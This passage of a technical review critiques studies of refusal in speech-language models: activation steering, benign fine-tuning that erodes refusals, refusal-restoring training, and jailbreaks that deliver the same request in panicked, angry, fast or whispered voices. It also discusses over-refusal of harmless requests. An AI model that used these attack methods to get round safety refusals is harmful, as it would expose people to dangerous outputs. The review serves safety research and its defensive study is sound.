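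| Model | Correction | Speech alone | Speech with text | AudioJailBench | MMAU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 56.6% | 48.8% | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 1.0% | 27.2% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
| | ReGap | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.0% | 66.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 57.6% | 35.2% | 45.6% | 76.2% |
| | ShiftDC | 2.2% | 35.0% | 6.6% | 29.2% |
| | ReGap | 14.2% | 16.6% | 9.2% | 76.8% |
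| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 20.8% | 22.4% | 26.4% | 77.6% |
| | ShiftDC | 10.4% | 17.2% | 18.2% | 71.2% |
| | ReGap | 8.8% | 14.1% | 16.9% | 76.8% |

On speech alone, ShiftDC has lower attack success than ReGap in the two smaller models, but it ruins their audio understanding. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on MMAU falls from 66.0% to 3.2%, and Guo and colleagues attribute such losses to unstable or meaningless output. The attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench can hide this damage because it is calculated only from answers that show the model understood the request, which excludes nonsense. ShiftDC's 1.0% attack success rate might therefore be based on only a few intelligible answers, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many there were.

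ShiftDC also needs a text version of every input, so spoken requests must be transcribed first. A developer who trusts the transcript could give it to the text model instead.

ReGap raised Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's average response time from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds. It barely changed accuracy on MMAU, which contains ordinary questions about speech, sounds and music, but Guo and colleagues didn't test harmless spoken requests that sound alarming. A method that encourages refusal is most likely to wrongly refuse requests of that kind.

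The paper's headline averages include images and video, so they can differ a lot from the audio results. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, ReGap cut the pooled rate from 64.1% to 27.8%, but the rate fell by 43 percentage points on speech alone and by less than 10 on video.

The MiniCPM-o-4.5 results also have a problem. The listed strength of the model's stronger correction for speech with text is 0.00, which would leave the activations unchanged. The threshold assigned 99% of harmful inputs to that setting, so ReGap should have had almost no effect on them. Yet the reported attack success rate for speech with text fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. The listed strength may be a misprint, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the results for the two Qwen models are more reliable.

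Guo and colleagues also added $r$ itself to the activations. This lowered attack success on speech alone to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 11.6% in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 2.6% in Qwen3-Omni. But it also reduced accuracy on OmniBench, which tests images and audio together, from 32.4% to 15.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 48.8% to 35.6% in Qwen3-Omni. The lower attack success still shows that a direction estimated entirely from typed requests can make models refuse spoken ones.

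### A model in which speech barely changes the signal

Wang and colleagues found that the signal hardly weakened in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when requests were given as speech alone. They converted AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and 500 benign ones into 11 formats, using synthetic speech for the audio. For each format, they computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests. This difference vector for speech had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the one for text and was 1.007 times as long.

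They also placed each request on a scale fixed by typed requests:

$$p(x) = \frac{(h(x) - \mu_{\text{benign}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}.$$

The average typed benign request scores 0, and the average typed harmful request scores 1. Harmful requests given in a single format, including speech, scored above 0.9 from layer 16 onward.

These numbers roughly show where benign spoken requests lie. The average gap between harmful and benign speech on this scale is 0.974 × 1.007, or about 0.98. If harmful speech averages between 0.9 and 1, benign speech averages between about −0.08 and 0.02, almost the same as typed benign requests. A threshold halfway between the typed groups would then also be about halfway between the spoken groups.

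This is encouraging for the transfer of a text-trained probe, but it is only an estimate from averages, which don't show how much the scores of individual requests overlap. It also assumes that both results describe similar layers, and the speech was synthetic.

The signal weakened when Wang and colleagues split a request between formats, for example, by typing a question about "the thing in the image" and putting the word "bomb" in the image. For text combined with images, audio or video, the harmful-minus-benign vector shrank to 0.45–0.72 of its length in text, and its cosine similarity with the text vector fell to 0.73–0.86. They attribute most of the weakening to the shorter length. Refusals fell to about 75% for text with images or video.

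Splitting a request may make it harder to recognize as harmful even if both parts are typed. A typed control with the same split would show how much of the effect comes from mixing formats.

Foo and Lee found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused every harmful spoken test request. In the next study, the same model refused 44% of a different set of spoken questions, each paired with a typed request for detailed steps. The low refusal rates for speech in some other studies may therefore be due more to the choice of requests and the accompanying typed text than to speech itself.

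### Steering with vectors estimated from speech

Lin and colleagues claim that speech activations can't support safety steering at all. They used a language model to rewrite each harmful question in the FigStep set as a similar but safe one. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. They converted both versions to synthetic speech, estimated their steering vectors from 100 pairs, and tested on the other 250.

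They first tried two vectors estimated from speech:

$$v_1 = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_2 = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}},$$

where both groups in $v_2$ are harmful requests. While the model generated its answer, they added 0.1 times the vector at each layer. Both vectors made the models less safe. Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with $v_1$ and 90.8% with $v_2$. For Kimi-Audio, the rate rose from 15.6% to 72.4% and 30.7%.

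Their own method, SARSteer, which Lin and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses a written refusal. They keep the spoken harmful question unchanged, add "I cannot assist with that" to the typed part of the prompt, and measure how the average activation changes:

$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}.$$

Adding this vector alone also made the models refuse more safe questions. To reduce that, they applied principal component analysis to the activations of 100 safe spoken questions. This finds the directions along which those activations vary most. They put the top ten directions in a matrix $U$ and removed that part of the vector:

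$$\hat{v}_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat{v}.$$

SARSteer cut harmful answers to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. Lin and colleagues also report a balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful questions refused and the share of safe questions not refused. It rose from 70.2% to about 80% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. Average scores on a general audio benchmark changed by 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

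For three newer models, they also give refusals of safe questions, so the share of harmful questions refused follows from the balanced rate.

| Model | Vector added | Harmful speech refused | Safe speech refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | None | 43.6% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| | Safe minus harmful | 1.6% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| | Refused minus answered | 8.4% | 0.8% | 52.3% |
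| | SARSteer | 61.2% | 0.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 91.6% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| | Safe minus harmful | 31.2% | 0.0% | 62.8% |
| | Refused minus answered | 48.8% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| | SARSteer | 89.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | None | 43.2% | 0.4% | 34.0% |
| | Safe minus harmful | 30.8% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| | Refused minus answered | 36.0% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| | SARSteer | 39.2% | 0.8% | 30.0% |

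SARSteer clearly helped Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, raising refusals of harmful speech by 18 points with almost no change on safe speech. In Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, harmful answers fell slightly, but so did refusals of harmful speech. In a sixth model, MiDashengLM, harmful answers on this test fell from 12.8% to zero, but the balanced refusal rate was only 53.2%. A model that refuses everything would score 50%, so MiDashengLM probably refused most of the safe questions too.

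The refusal counts are approximate because Lin and colleagues count any answer as a refusal if it contains a listed word or phrase, including "avoid" and "It's important to note". Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of harmful questions by this count, while a separate model judged 51.6% of its answers harmful. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% of the answers counted as both. Some of this overlap may be due to errors by the judge model. When human annotators checked 500 answers, they found 43 safe ones that the judge had marked as harmful, all of them refusals followed by harmless discussion of the topic.

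### Can speech activations be steered?

The failure of the safe-minus-harmful vector is much weaker evidence for Lin and colleagues' claim than it looks, because the vector points the wrong way to cause refusals. Arditi and colleagues caused refusals in text models by adding the opposite vector, harmful minus harmless. Adding safe minus harmful moves a request toward the ones the model normally answers, so refusals should fall. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, refusals of harmful speech fell from 43.6% to 1.6%, as expected from the text results.

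Foo and Lee tested the opposite sign on the same model, adding a harmful-minus-benign direction estimated from speech to the layer 16 activations of benign spoken requests. The refusal margin rose by 7.24, compared with a change of −0.24 for random directions. Although measured only on the first output token, this result directly contradicts the claim that harmful-versus-safe directions from speech are too noisy to steer with. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, since both studies include Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

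Lin and colleagues base their explanation on t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio. Typed harmful and safe questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle layers, while spoken questions were separate in every layer they examined. They argue that this leaves no shared region in which steering could work.

Steering can work even when two groups don't overlap, because adding the difference between their averages moves one average exactly onto the other, however far apart they are. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between groups, so the plots can't show how large a step would be needed. The early separation might come from the recordings, since the backbone has done little processing by then and the paired questions often differ by only a few words. A difference in length or sound quality between the two sets could separate them and would also become part of the steering vector.

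Lin and colleagues support the plots with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged. Linear CKA between harmful and safe questions was 0.67 in text but only 0.06 in speech. CKA can't measure the gap they describe, because it subtracts each set's average first and so wouldn't change if the activations for all the safe questions shifted by the same amount. The low value for speech does suggest that the difference in activation between a harmful spoken question and its safe version varies from pair to pair, which would make an average difference less useful for steering.

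SARSteer's success is hard to reconcile with the broad claim. It estimates a vector from prompts that contain speech and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers a spoken question. The vector that Guo and colleagues estimated from typed requests also increased refusals of spoken requests. D'Incà and colleagues similarly used directions from text to steer models on images and video. The narrower claim that written refusals give a better vector than comparisons between spoken requests could still be right.

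The refused-minus-answered vector is the best evidence for that narrower claim. It points in the direction that should cause refusals, and the same kind of contrast worked when Guo and colleagues estimated it from text. But when Lin and colleagues applied a vector estimated from speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's refusal rate for harmful speech fell from 43.6% to 8.4%.

The requests that a model refuses may differ in topic from those it answers, and with only 100 harmful questions, the vector could mostly reflect that difference. Foo and Lee's result doesn't settle this because they used a different contrast. The two contrasts may give different directions even in text. *HARC* finds that in Qwen2.5-7B, unlike in some other models, the harmfulness and refusal directions don't come closer together in the middle layers.

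A simple test would be to subtract the refused-minus-answered vector. If refusals rose, the vector would contain a usable refusal signal with the wrong sign, perhaps because of an error in the code. If refusals fell whether researchers added or subtracted the vector, it would probably be disrupting refusal in general. Researchers could then add random vectors of the same length to check whether any disturbance of that size lowers refusals.

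## How further training changes refusal of spoken requests

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike steering, which changes its activations only while it runs. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three speech-language models on ordinary spoken questions. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's attack success rate rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. Training can also strengthen refusals. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) moved the activations of harmful requests toward refusal in three generations of Qwen models, and the models gave fewer harmful answers to typed, spoken and mixed input.

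### Choosing harmless clips that resemble harmful ones

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They froze the audio encoders and trained only the backbones, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Most of their experiments used SD-QA, a set of 6,083 factual questions that people read aloud in 11 English accents.

They expected harmless clips to do more damage if a model represents them much like harmful requests. To test this, they converted each clip to a vector of length 1 and found its cosine distance to the nearest harmful clip:

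$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_j \left(1 - e_i^{\text{harmless}} \cdot e_j^{\text{harmful}}\right).$$

They then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the clips, or on random selections of the same size.

The ranking depends on which model produces the vectors. Roh and colleagues measured closeness in meaning by transcribing the clips and using Sentence-BERT, a text model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They measured closeness in sound with WavLM, a speech model whose vectors emphasize the speaker, intonation and recording conditions, and used Whisper's encoder to capture both meaning and sound. They also ranked the clips with each model's own encoder.

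A question about which organization the 9/11 attackers belonged to was closest in meaning to a request about terrorists infiltrating a government agency. The question "When was the polio vaccine developed?" was closest, by Whisper's vectors, to a request for help hacking a corporate network. Someone screening the training data for harmful content would have no reason to remove either question.

### Which clips weakened refusals most

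The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, read by a synthetic voice. Before further training, the rates were 4.62% for Kimi-Audio, 7.69% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Model | How the clips were chosen | 25% of clips | 50% of clips | 75% of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | At random | 5.38% | 2.88% | 32.69% |
| | Own encoder | 58.08% | 30.00% | 34.62% |
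| | Meaning | 87.12% | 27.50% | 16.92% |
| | Sound | 34.62% | 1.54% | 19.23% |
| | Both | 33.08% | 7.31% | 4.68% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | At random | 13.85% | 18.27% | 24.62% |
| | Own encoder | 14.81% | 18.85% | 19.23% |
| | Meaning | 20.19% | 14.23% | 32.12% |
| | Sound | 2.88% | 2.88% | 3.65% |
| | Both | 21.35% | 24.42% | 23.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | At random | 5.19% | 12.31% | 10.96% |
| | Own encoder (both) | 30.09% | 37.69% | 8.59% |
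| | Meaning | 9.42% | 12.50% | 2.69% |
| | Sound | 23.46% | 23.27% | 2.50% |

Roh and colleagues conclude that closeness in meaning does the most damage in Kimi-Audio, closeness in sound in Qwen2.5-Omni, and closeness in both in Audio Flamingo 3. The evidence is clearest for Kimi-Audio with a quarter of the clips. In Audio Flamingo 3, choosing clips by both led to only six more harmful answers out of 520 than choosing by meaning at 25%, and choosing by meaning did more damage at 75%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, choosing clips with the model's own Whisper-based encoder did more damage than choosing them by sound at every size.

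They attribute the differences to architecture, such as how much each projector compresses the audio, but the training settings also differed. Kimi-Audio was trained at ten times Audio Flamingo 3's learning rate and went through the clips five times instead of three.

The results also look unstable. Kimi-Audio's rate ranged from 4.68% to 34.62% across selections of 75% of the clips, even though any two such selections share at least two thirds of their clips. In Audio Flamingo 3, the rate was 2.88% for the quarter of clips closest in sound and 5.96% for the farthest quarter, both well below the 13.85% for a random quarter. The paper gives one value for each condition, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance variation between training runs.

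Kimi-Audio's 87.12% rate of harmful answers on AdvBench is especially sensitive to background noise in the training clips and to the choice of test prompts. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the training clips, again choosing the quarter closest in meaning to the AdvBench requests, the rate was 0.96%. With traffic noise, it was 18.46%. On SafetyBench, a different set of 939 harmful prompts, the model that reached 87.12% on AdvBench gave harmful answers to only 26.30%, up from 14.16% before training. The effect may have been so much larger on AdvBench because the training clips were chosen for their closeness to its requests.

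The results also depended on the training dataset. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed at or below 1.54% after training on two other sets of questions, while Kimi-Audio reached 71.15% after training on MMSU, whose answers are single letters. Training on clips with written-out reasoning barely changed the AdvBench rates of the two models Roh and colleagues tried it on.

The evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of clips. Fine-tuning on random selections of clips raised the attack success rate at every selection size in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect after fine-tuning Qwen models on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers, some of them refusals. On speech alone, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.17% to 19.83% in Qwen2-Audio and from 8.63% to 12.74% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

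### Training on transcripts instead of speech

Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the same clips to test whether the damage comes from speech in particular. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. With the quarter of clips closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's attack success on spoken requests fell from 7.69% to 2.12% after training on transcripts, but rose to 20.19% after training on speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rose in both cases, but more with transcripts (from 0.19% to 16.35%) than with speech (to 9.42%).

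One proposed explanation is that Audio Flamingo 3's projector places speech far from typed text in the backbone's input space, so training on text doesn't affect the model's refusal of spoken requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text lie closer together, so training on text disrupts refusal of both spoken and typed requests. This is a guess, since it rests on only two models, which also differed in their training settings. It also doesn't explain why training on transcripts made Audio Flamingo 3 safer.

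Some of these changes may come from the short answers in SD-QA, which are often just a name or a date. A model trained on them might answer harmful requests so briefly that the classifier doesn't count the answers as harmful, even if the model refuses no more often than before.

### Measuring the refusal signal at each layer

Roh and colleagues then looked for a refusal signal inside the two backbones. At each layer, they estimated the direction from answered to refused AdvBench requests, using the original model's activations at the last prompt position. They averaged the activations' projections onto this direction over all 520 requests, before and after training. In both original models, the average projection rose sharply between layers 20 and 26, near the end of the backbone. The table gives approximate values at layer 26 for clips chosen by meaning.

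| Model | Training | Average projection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 186 | 7.69% |
| | Speech, 25% of clips | 34 | 20.19% |
| | Speech, 75% of clips | 8 | 32.12% |
| | Transcripts, 25% of clips | Close to 186 | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 310 | 0.19% |
| | Speech, 25% of clips | 37 | 9.42% |
| | Transcripts, 25% of clips | 42 | 16.35% |

A lower projection is associated with more harmful answers in Audio Flamingo 3, but less consistently in Qwen2.5-Omni. At this layer, the projection is slightly higher after training on transcripts than after training on speech, although Roh and colleagues say that training on transcripts suppressed the signal more deeply. The speech-trained model lost 88% of its projection but still gave no harmful answer to about 91% of the requests.

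Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal direction is especially unreliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so the average for answered requests is the activation for a single prompt. If that prompt was unusually long or about an unusual topic, the direction would reflect that too. Audio Flamingo 3's direction is better because it uses 40 answered requests, but the 480 requests counted as refused include every request whose answer the classifier didn't judge harmful. Some of those answers may have been irrelevant or confused rather than refusals.

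The drop would be hard to interpret even if the direction were a good one. Late activations at the last position determine the first word of the answer, so training on short factual answers could shift them for all requests. If the projections of harmless requests fell by the same amount, the model might still separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before. The paper doesn't report projections for harmless requests or a comparison with random directions.

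### Does the model still recognize harm?

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but stop refusing. Their main argument for continued detection is that the encoder is frozen, so a spoken request produces the same encoder output before and after training.

That shows that the words are still available to the backbone. But the backbone may no longer represent the request as harmful, because the training changed the weights it uses to compute harmfulness from the words. The appendix contains no probe or other direct measure of the backbone's harmfulness representation after training.

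It does include a test of reasoning on spoken questions. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points in Kimi-Audio and 4.0 in Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni. These tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 52.5% before training and 48.5% after, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of ability in that model. None of the tasks requires recognizing harm.

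Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of further training directly in text models, which they fine-tuned on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same in three text models used for writing code. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples, then trained new probes to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 benign ones. Attack success reached 97% to 98%, yet the probes' AUROC in the late layers stayed above 0.97. They note that because the probes were trained separately on each version, this shows that harm is still readable but doesn't show that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

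These results make it plausible that speech-language models still recognize harmful requests after further training, since recognition survived training aimed far more directly at producing harmful answers. But the results contradict Roh and colleagues' claim that speech-language models differ in this respect from text models, in which they say fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal.

Testing the claim in speech would require matched harmful and benign recordings, and the model's activations on them before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could train a harmfulness probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, then train a second probe on the fine-tuned model. If only the second probe worked, the fine-tuned model would still encode harmfulness, but in a different form that its refusal mechanism might no longer be able to use.

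### Recovery with a system prompt

The paper's best evidence that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests is behavioral. Roh and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. On AdvBench, attack success fell from 65.58% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, the rates fell to between 0.43% and 5.92%.

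Fine-tuning evidently hadn't erased the models' ability to refuse. If the models refused only harmful requests, they must also still be able to tell which requests are harmful. But Roh and colleagues didn't test harmless requests under this prompt, and a model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of zero. The models may well have done so, given how much a similar prompt raised refusals of harmless requests in the study by Feng and colleagues.

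They also call these the most vulnerable versions of the models, although each model has a version with a higher AdvBench rate. For Kimi-Audio, they tested the prompt on a version trained on MMSU, not the one that reached 87.12%.

### Training activations toward refusal

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang et al.) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests more often. GPT-4-Turbo changed one to three words in each of 700 harmful questions to make it harmless. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend cats. A synthetic voice read both versions, and each recording came with a typed instruction to answer the question.

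Their method starts from the fact that refusals in these models usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The score of "I" as the first word is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final-layer activation at the last position and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. To get activations for refused requests, they added a typed note telling the model to refuse. They then averaged the difference from the harmless versions:

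$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(h_n^{\text{refused harmful}} - h_n^{\text{harmless}}\right).$$

They formed $\Delta^s$ by keeping only the coordinates of $\Delta$ that raise the score of "I", those where $w_p \Delta_p$ is positive, and setting the rest to zero. In an invented example, $w$ = (2, −1, 1) and $\Delta$ = (1, 1, −0.5). The products are 2, −1 and −0.5, so adding all of $\Delta$ raises the score by 0.5, while adding only its first coordinate raises it by 2.

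The training targets are the original model's activations plus $\Delta^s$ for harmful questions and minus $\Delta^s$ for harmless ones. The loss is the squared distance from these targets plus a penalty on changes to the weights. Yang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it requires no written answers, but it still requires questions labeled as harmful or harmless.

About 51% of the coordinates raised the score of "I", close to the half expected from a random vector. For Qwen2-Audio, the paper keeps only the quarter of coordinates with the largest products. This selection always raises the score of "I", so a random vector treated the same way might work as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

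The next table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer before and after training, on the 350 questions from the team's earlier benchmark. The last column gives refusals of harmless questions. Qwen-Audio can't take speech without text.

| Model | Speech with typed instruction | Text only | Speech only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.65% → 7.54% | 19.49% → 0.46% | – | 1.14% → 2.51% |
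| Qwen2-Audio | 28.11% → 5.94% | 10.93% → 2.80% | 6.17% → 2.40% | 1.31% → 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.00% → 2.06% | 13.09% → 2.69% | 8.63% → 1.66% | 1.66% → 2.17% |

The refusal rate for harmless questions rose by an average of only 0.88 percentage points. Helpfulness in spoken conversation barely changed in the two newer models, but fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10 in Qwen-Audio.

All the training questions were spoken, but the models also gave far fewer harmful answers to typed questions after training. So in these models, refusals of typed and spoken requests seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms, at least near the output.

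The Qwen-Audio result also helps explain the earlier plots, where the model's activations for harmful and harmless spoken questions were mixed together. After training, the model refused most new harmful questions but few harmless ones, even though its encoder was frozen, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to tell the two apart. This doesn't show that the original model recognized the harm, because training may have taught the backbone to use that information.

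### Why refusals of harmless questions rose so little

Training on closely matched questions seems to be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method that trains the model on only the first word of the answer. When they replaced the matched harmless questions with unrelated ones, refusals of harmless questions rose from 7.83% to 18.06% in Qwen-Audio and from 10.11% to 16.63% in Qwen2-Audio. Harmless questions that contain alarming words may teach a model not to refuse because of those words alone.

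The penalty on weight changes mattered too. Without it, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.14% of harmless questions after training on activations, compared with 2.06% with it.

The test was also fairly easy because its harmless questions, like those used in training, are close variations on harmful ones. When Liao and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio with this method on their own data, which had different harmless questions, refusals of spoken XSTest prompts rose by 11.33 percentage points. The difference between the two results could come from the data, the test or both.

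Their comparison also shows little protection against prompts designed to get around refusals. Unsafe answers fell from 12.55% to 11.61% on one benchmark and from 42.45% to 38.71% on another, but rose from 16.70% to 26.32% on a third. Yang and colleagues designed the method for plain questions and acknowledge that such attacks may still work. Lin and colleagues also found no improvement when they retrained Qwen2-Audio with 100 samples, and attribute this mainly to the small amount of data.

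One possible weakness is that the training targets only the activation that determines the first word. Tian and colleagues found 32 requests that one of their code models, after harmful fine-tuning, had an initial probability of at least 0.9 of refusing. In 22 of those cases, the model began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. This doesn't undermine the results on plain questions, because Yang and colleagues judged the responses and not just their opening words. Checking how the retrained models' answers to the harder prompts begin would show whether the models start to refuse and then comply, or never refuse at all.

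## The same words in another accent, emotion or speaking style

Ideally, a speaker's accent, emotion or pace wouldn't change whether a model refuses a request, because the words are the same. But Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice and to 38 when the voice was panicked. Other studies disagree about how much emotion matters. The effects of accents and echoing rooms are harder to interpret, because both can also make the words harder to recognize.

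### One transcript in six deliveries

Qian and Li took 100 harmful requests from text benchmarks and used a commercial speech synthesizer to read each one aloud in six different ways. They dropped five requests, three of them because a transcript of the speech differed from the text in at least 5% of the words. They set all the recordings to the same loudness. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it and it had more than 50 tokens of substantive harmful content.

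The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio.

| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 | Rate | Words per minute | Pitch variance relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 40.0% | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 36.8% | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 29.5% | 120 | 0.4 |
| Any of the six | 44 | 46.3% | – | – |

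Every non-neutral delivery produced at least seven times as many harmful answers as neutral speech, though these deliveries have little in common acoustically. Panicked speech is faster than neutral speech and varies more in pitch, while whispered speech is slower and varies less. Qian and Li suggest that safety training may include little emotionally intense speech. But fast speech and whispering aren't especially emotional, so a broader explanation fits better, that the model may refuse less reliably whenever speech differs from the neutral speech it usually receives.

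The commanding delivery also used a different speaker. Qian and Li used one female voice for the other five deliveries but couldn't make it low enough to sound commanding, so they switched to a male voice. The 29 harmful answers could therefore be due to the speaker, the delivery or both.

### One recording or any of six

The last row of the table counts a request as a success if any of its six recordings got a harmful answer, so it isn't comparable with the 4 of 95 for a single neutral recording. Six neutral attempts per request might also succeed on more than four requests. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance, about 22 of the 95 requests would succeed at least once. It is fairer to compare single recordings, where the difference is already large, at 38 against 4.

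Trying all six deliveries adds surprisingly little to using panic alone. Of the 95 requests, 44 got a harmful answer in at least one delivery, and on average each of those succeeded in nearly four of the six. If success in one delivery were independent of success in the others, about 84 requests would have succeeded at least once. Leaving out the commanding voice reduces the total from 44 to 40. Perhaps the model refuses some requests by only a small margin, so almost any unusual delivery is enough to get a harmful answer.

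Qian and Li also compared emotional voices with emotional wording, such as phrases that add urgency or anger to a request. Emotional wording in a flat voice got 11 harmful answers, neutral wording in emotional voices got 44, and the combination got 48. They conclude that the voice matters much more than the wording. But the 44 again counts a request if any of its six recordings got a harmful answer, and they don't say how many versions of the emotional wording they tried for each request. If they tried only one, the fair comparison is between 11 and the 28 to 38 for single deliveries, so the voice still has the larger effect, but by a smaller margin.

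The evidence for GPT-4o is much weaker. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 15 of the 95 requests when a harmful answer to any of six recordings counted, and to 2.1% of requests in a single neutral recording. If each of six independent attempts had a 2.1% chance of success, about 11 requests would get a harmful answer, which is not far below 15. Repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the number expected from repetition alone is probably lower than 11. Results for individual deliveries would settle whether delivery matters, but Qian and Li don't give them for GPT-4o.

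The reported best-of-six rate is 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, against a single-attempt baseline of 2.3% to 3.4%, and 39.8% for SALMONN, against a baseline of 5.1% to 7.2%. SALMONN's baseline is surprisingly low for a model with little safety training. In JALMBench, its 13-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 38.6% of plain spoken requests. The 50-token rule may account for some of the difference.

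### Human speakers and recognition of the words

In a small test with human voices, three people each recorded the same 20 requests. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25 of 60 recordings in a coached panicked voice and 19 of 60 in a commanding one. These rates are close to those for synthetic speech. Qian and Li report no rate for the same people speaking neutrally, so the test shows that the model sometimes answers harmful requests from human voices but doesn't establish whether panic caused it to.

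They also played recordings on a smartphone one meter from the microphone in a quiet room. The model still gave some harmful answers, though fewer than when it received the files directly. Without exact counts, it is hard to say how much the effect weakened.

Mishearing probably doesn't explain the main result. The transcript check removed the recordings with the most recognition errors, and a model needs to understand a request fairly well to write a substantive harmful answer to it. But the check didn't test what Qwen2-Audio itself recognized, so panicked speech could still have obscured a word that would normally trigger a refusal.

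### What changed inside Qwen2-Audio

In work they describe as exploratory, Qian and Li looked for changes in the activations at layer 14 on a separate set of 200 examples. The cosine similarity between the activations and a "refusal centroid", apparently the average activation for refused requests, fell from 0.92 to 0.65 with emotional delivery. They also estimated a refusal direction by adapting a method from Arditi and colleagues. The average projection onto this direction was +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast, −0.24 for commanding and −0.31 for panicked.

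These projections suggest that the refusal signal weakens, but they don't match the behavior exactly. Commanding speech had a lower projection than fast speech but got three fewer harmful answers. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model that is about to answer a request, for whatever reason, will usually have activations less like those for refused requests.

To look for a cause, they replaced the output of a single attention head, one of the units within a layer that move information between positions. They chose it by scoring every head on

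$$I = \text{AUROC} \times |\Delta\text{Ref}|,$$

where AUROC measures how well a probe on that head separated harmful from refusal-aligned activations, and $\Delta\text{Ref}$ is the change in similarity to the refusal centroid between neutral and panicked speech. The winning head had an AUROC of 0.81 and a change of 0.27. On held-out examples, harmful answers became less frequent when they replaced its output with "benign" activations, and random replacements had little effect.

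The paper gives no rates for this experiment, and it isn't clear whether the benign activations came from harmless requests or from the same harmful requests in a neutral voice. If they came from harmless requests, the replacement could have removed information about the request itself. The same harmful request in a neutral voice would be a much better control, because only the delivery would differ.

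The description of the search also has an error or an omission. Qian and Li scored 784 heads, 28 in each of 28 layers, but Billa recorded activations from Qwen2-Audio as far up as layer 31. The search may have left out some layers, or the paper may describe a different model's structure, so the choice of this head needs checking.

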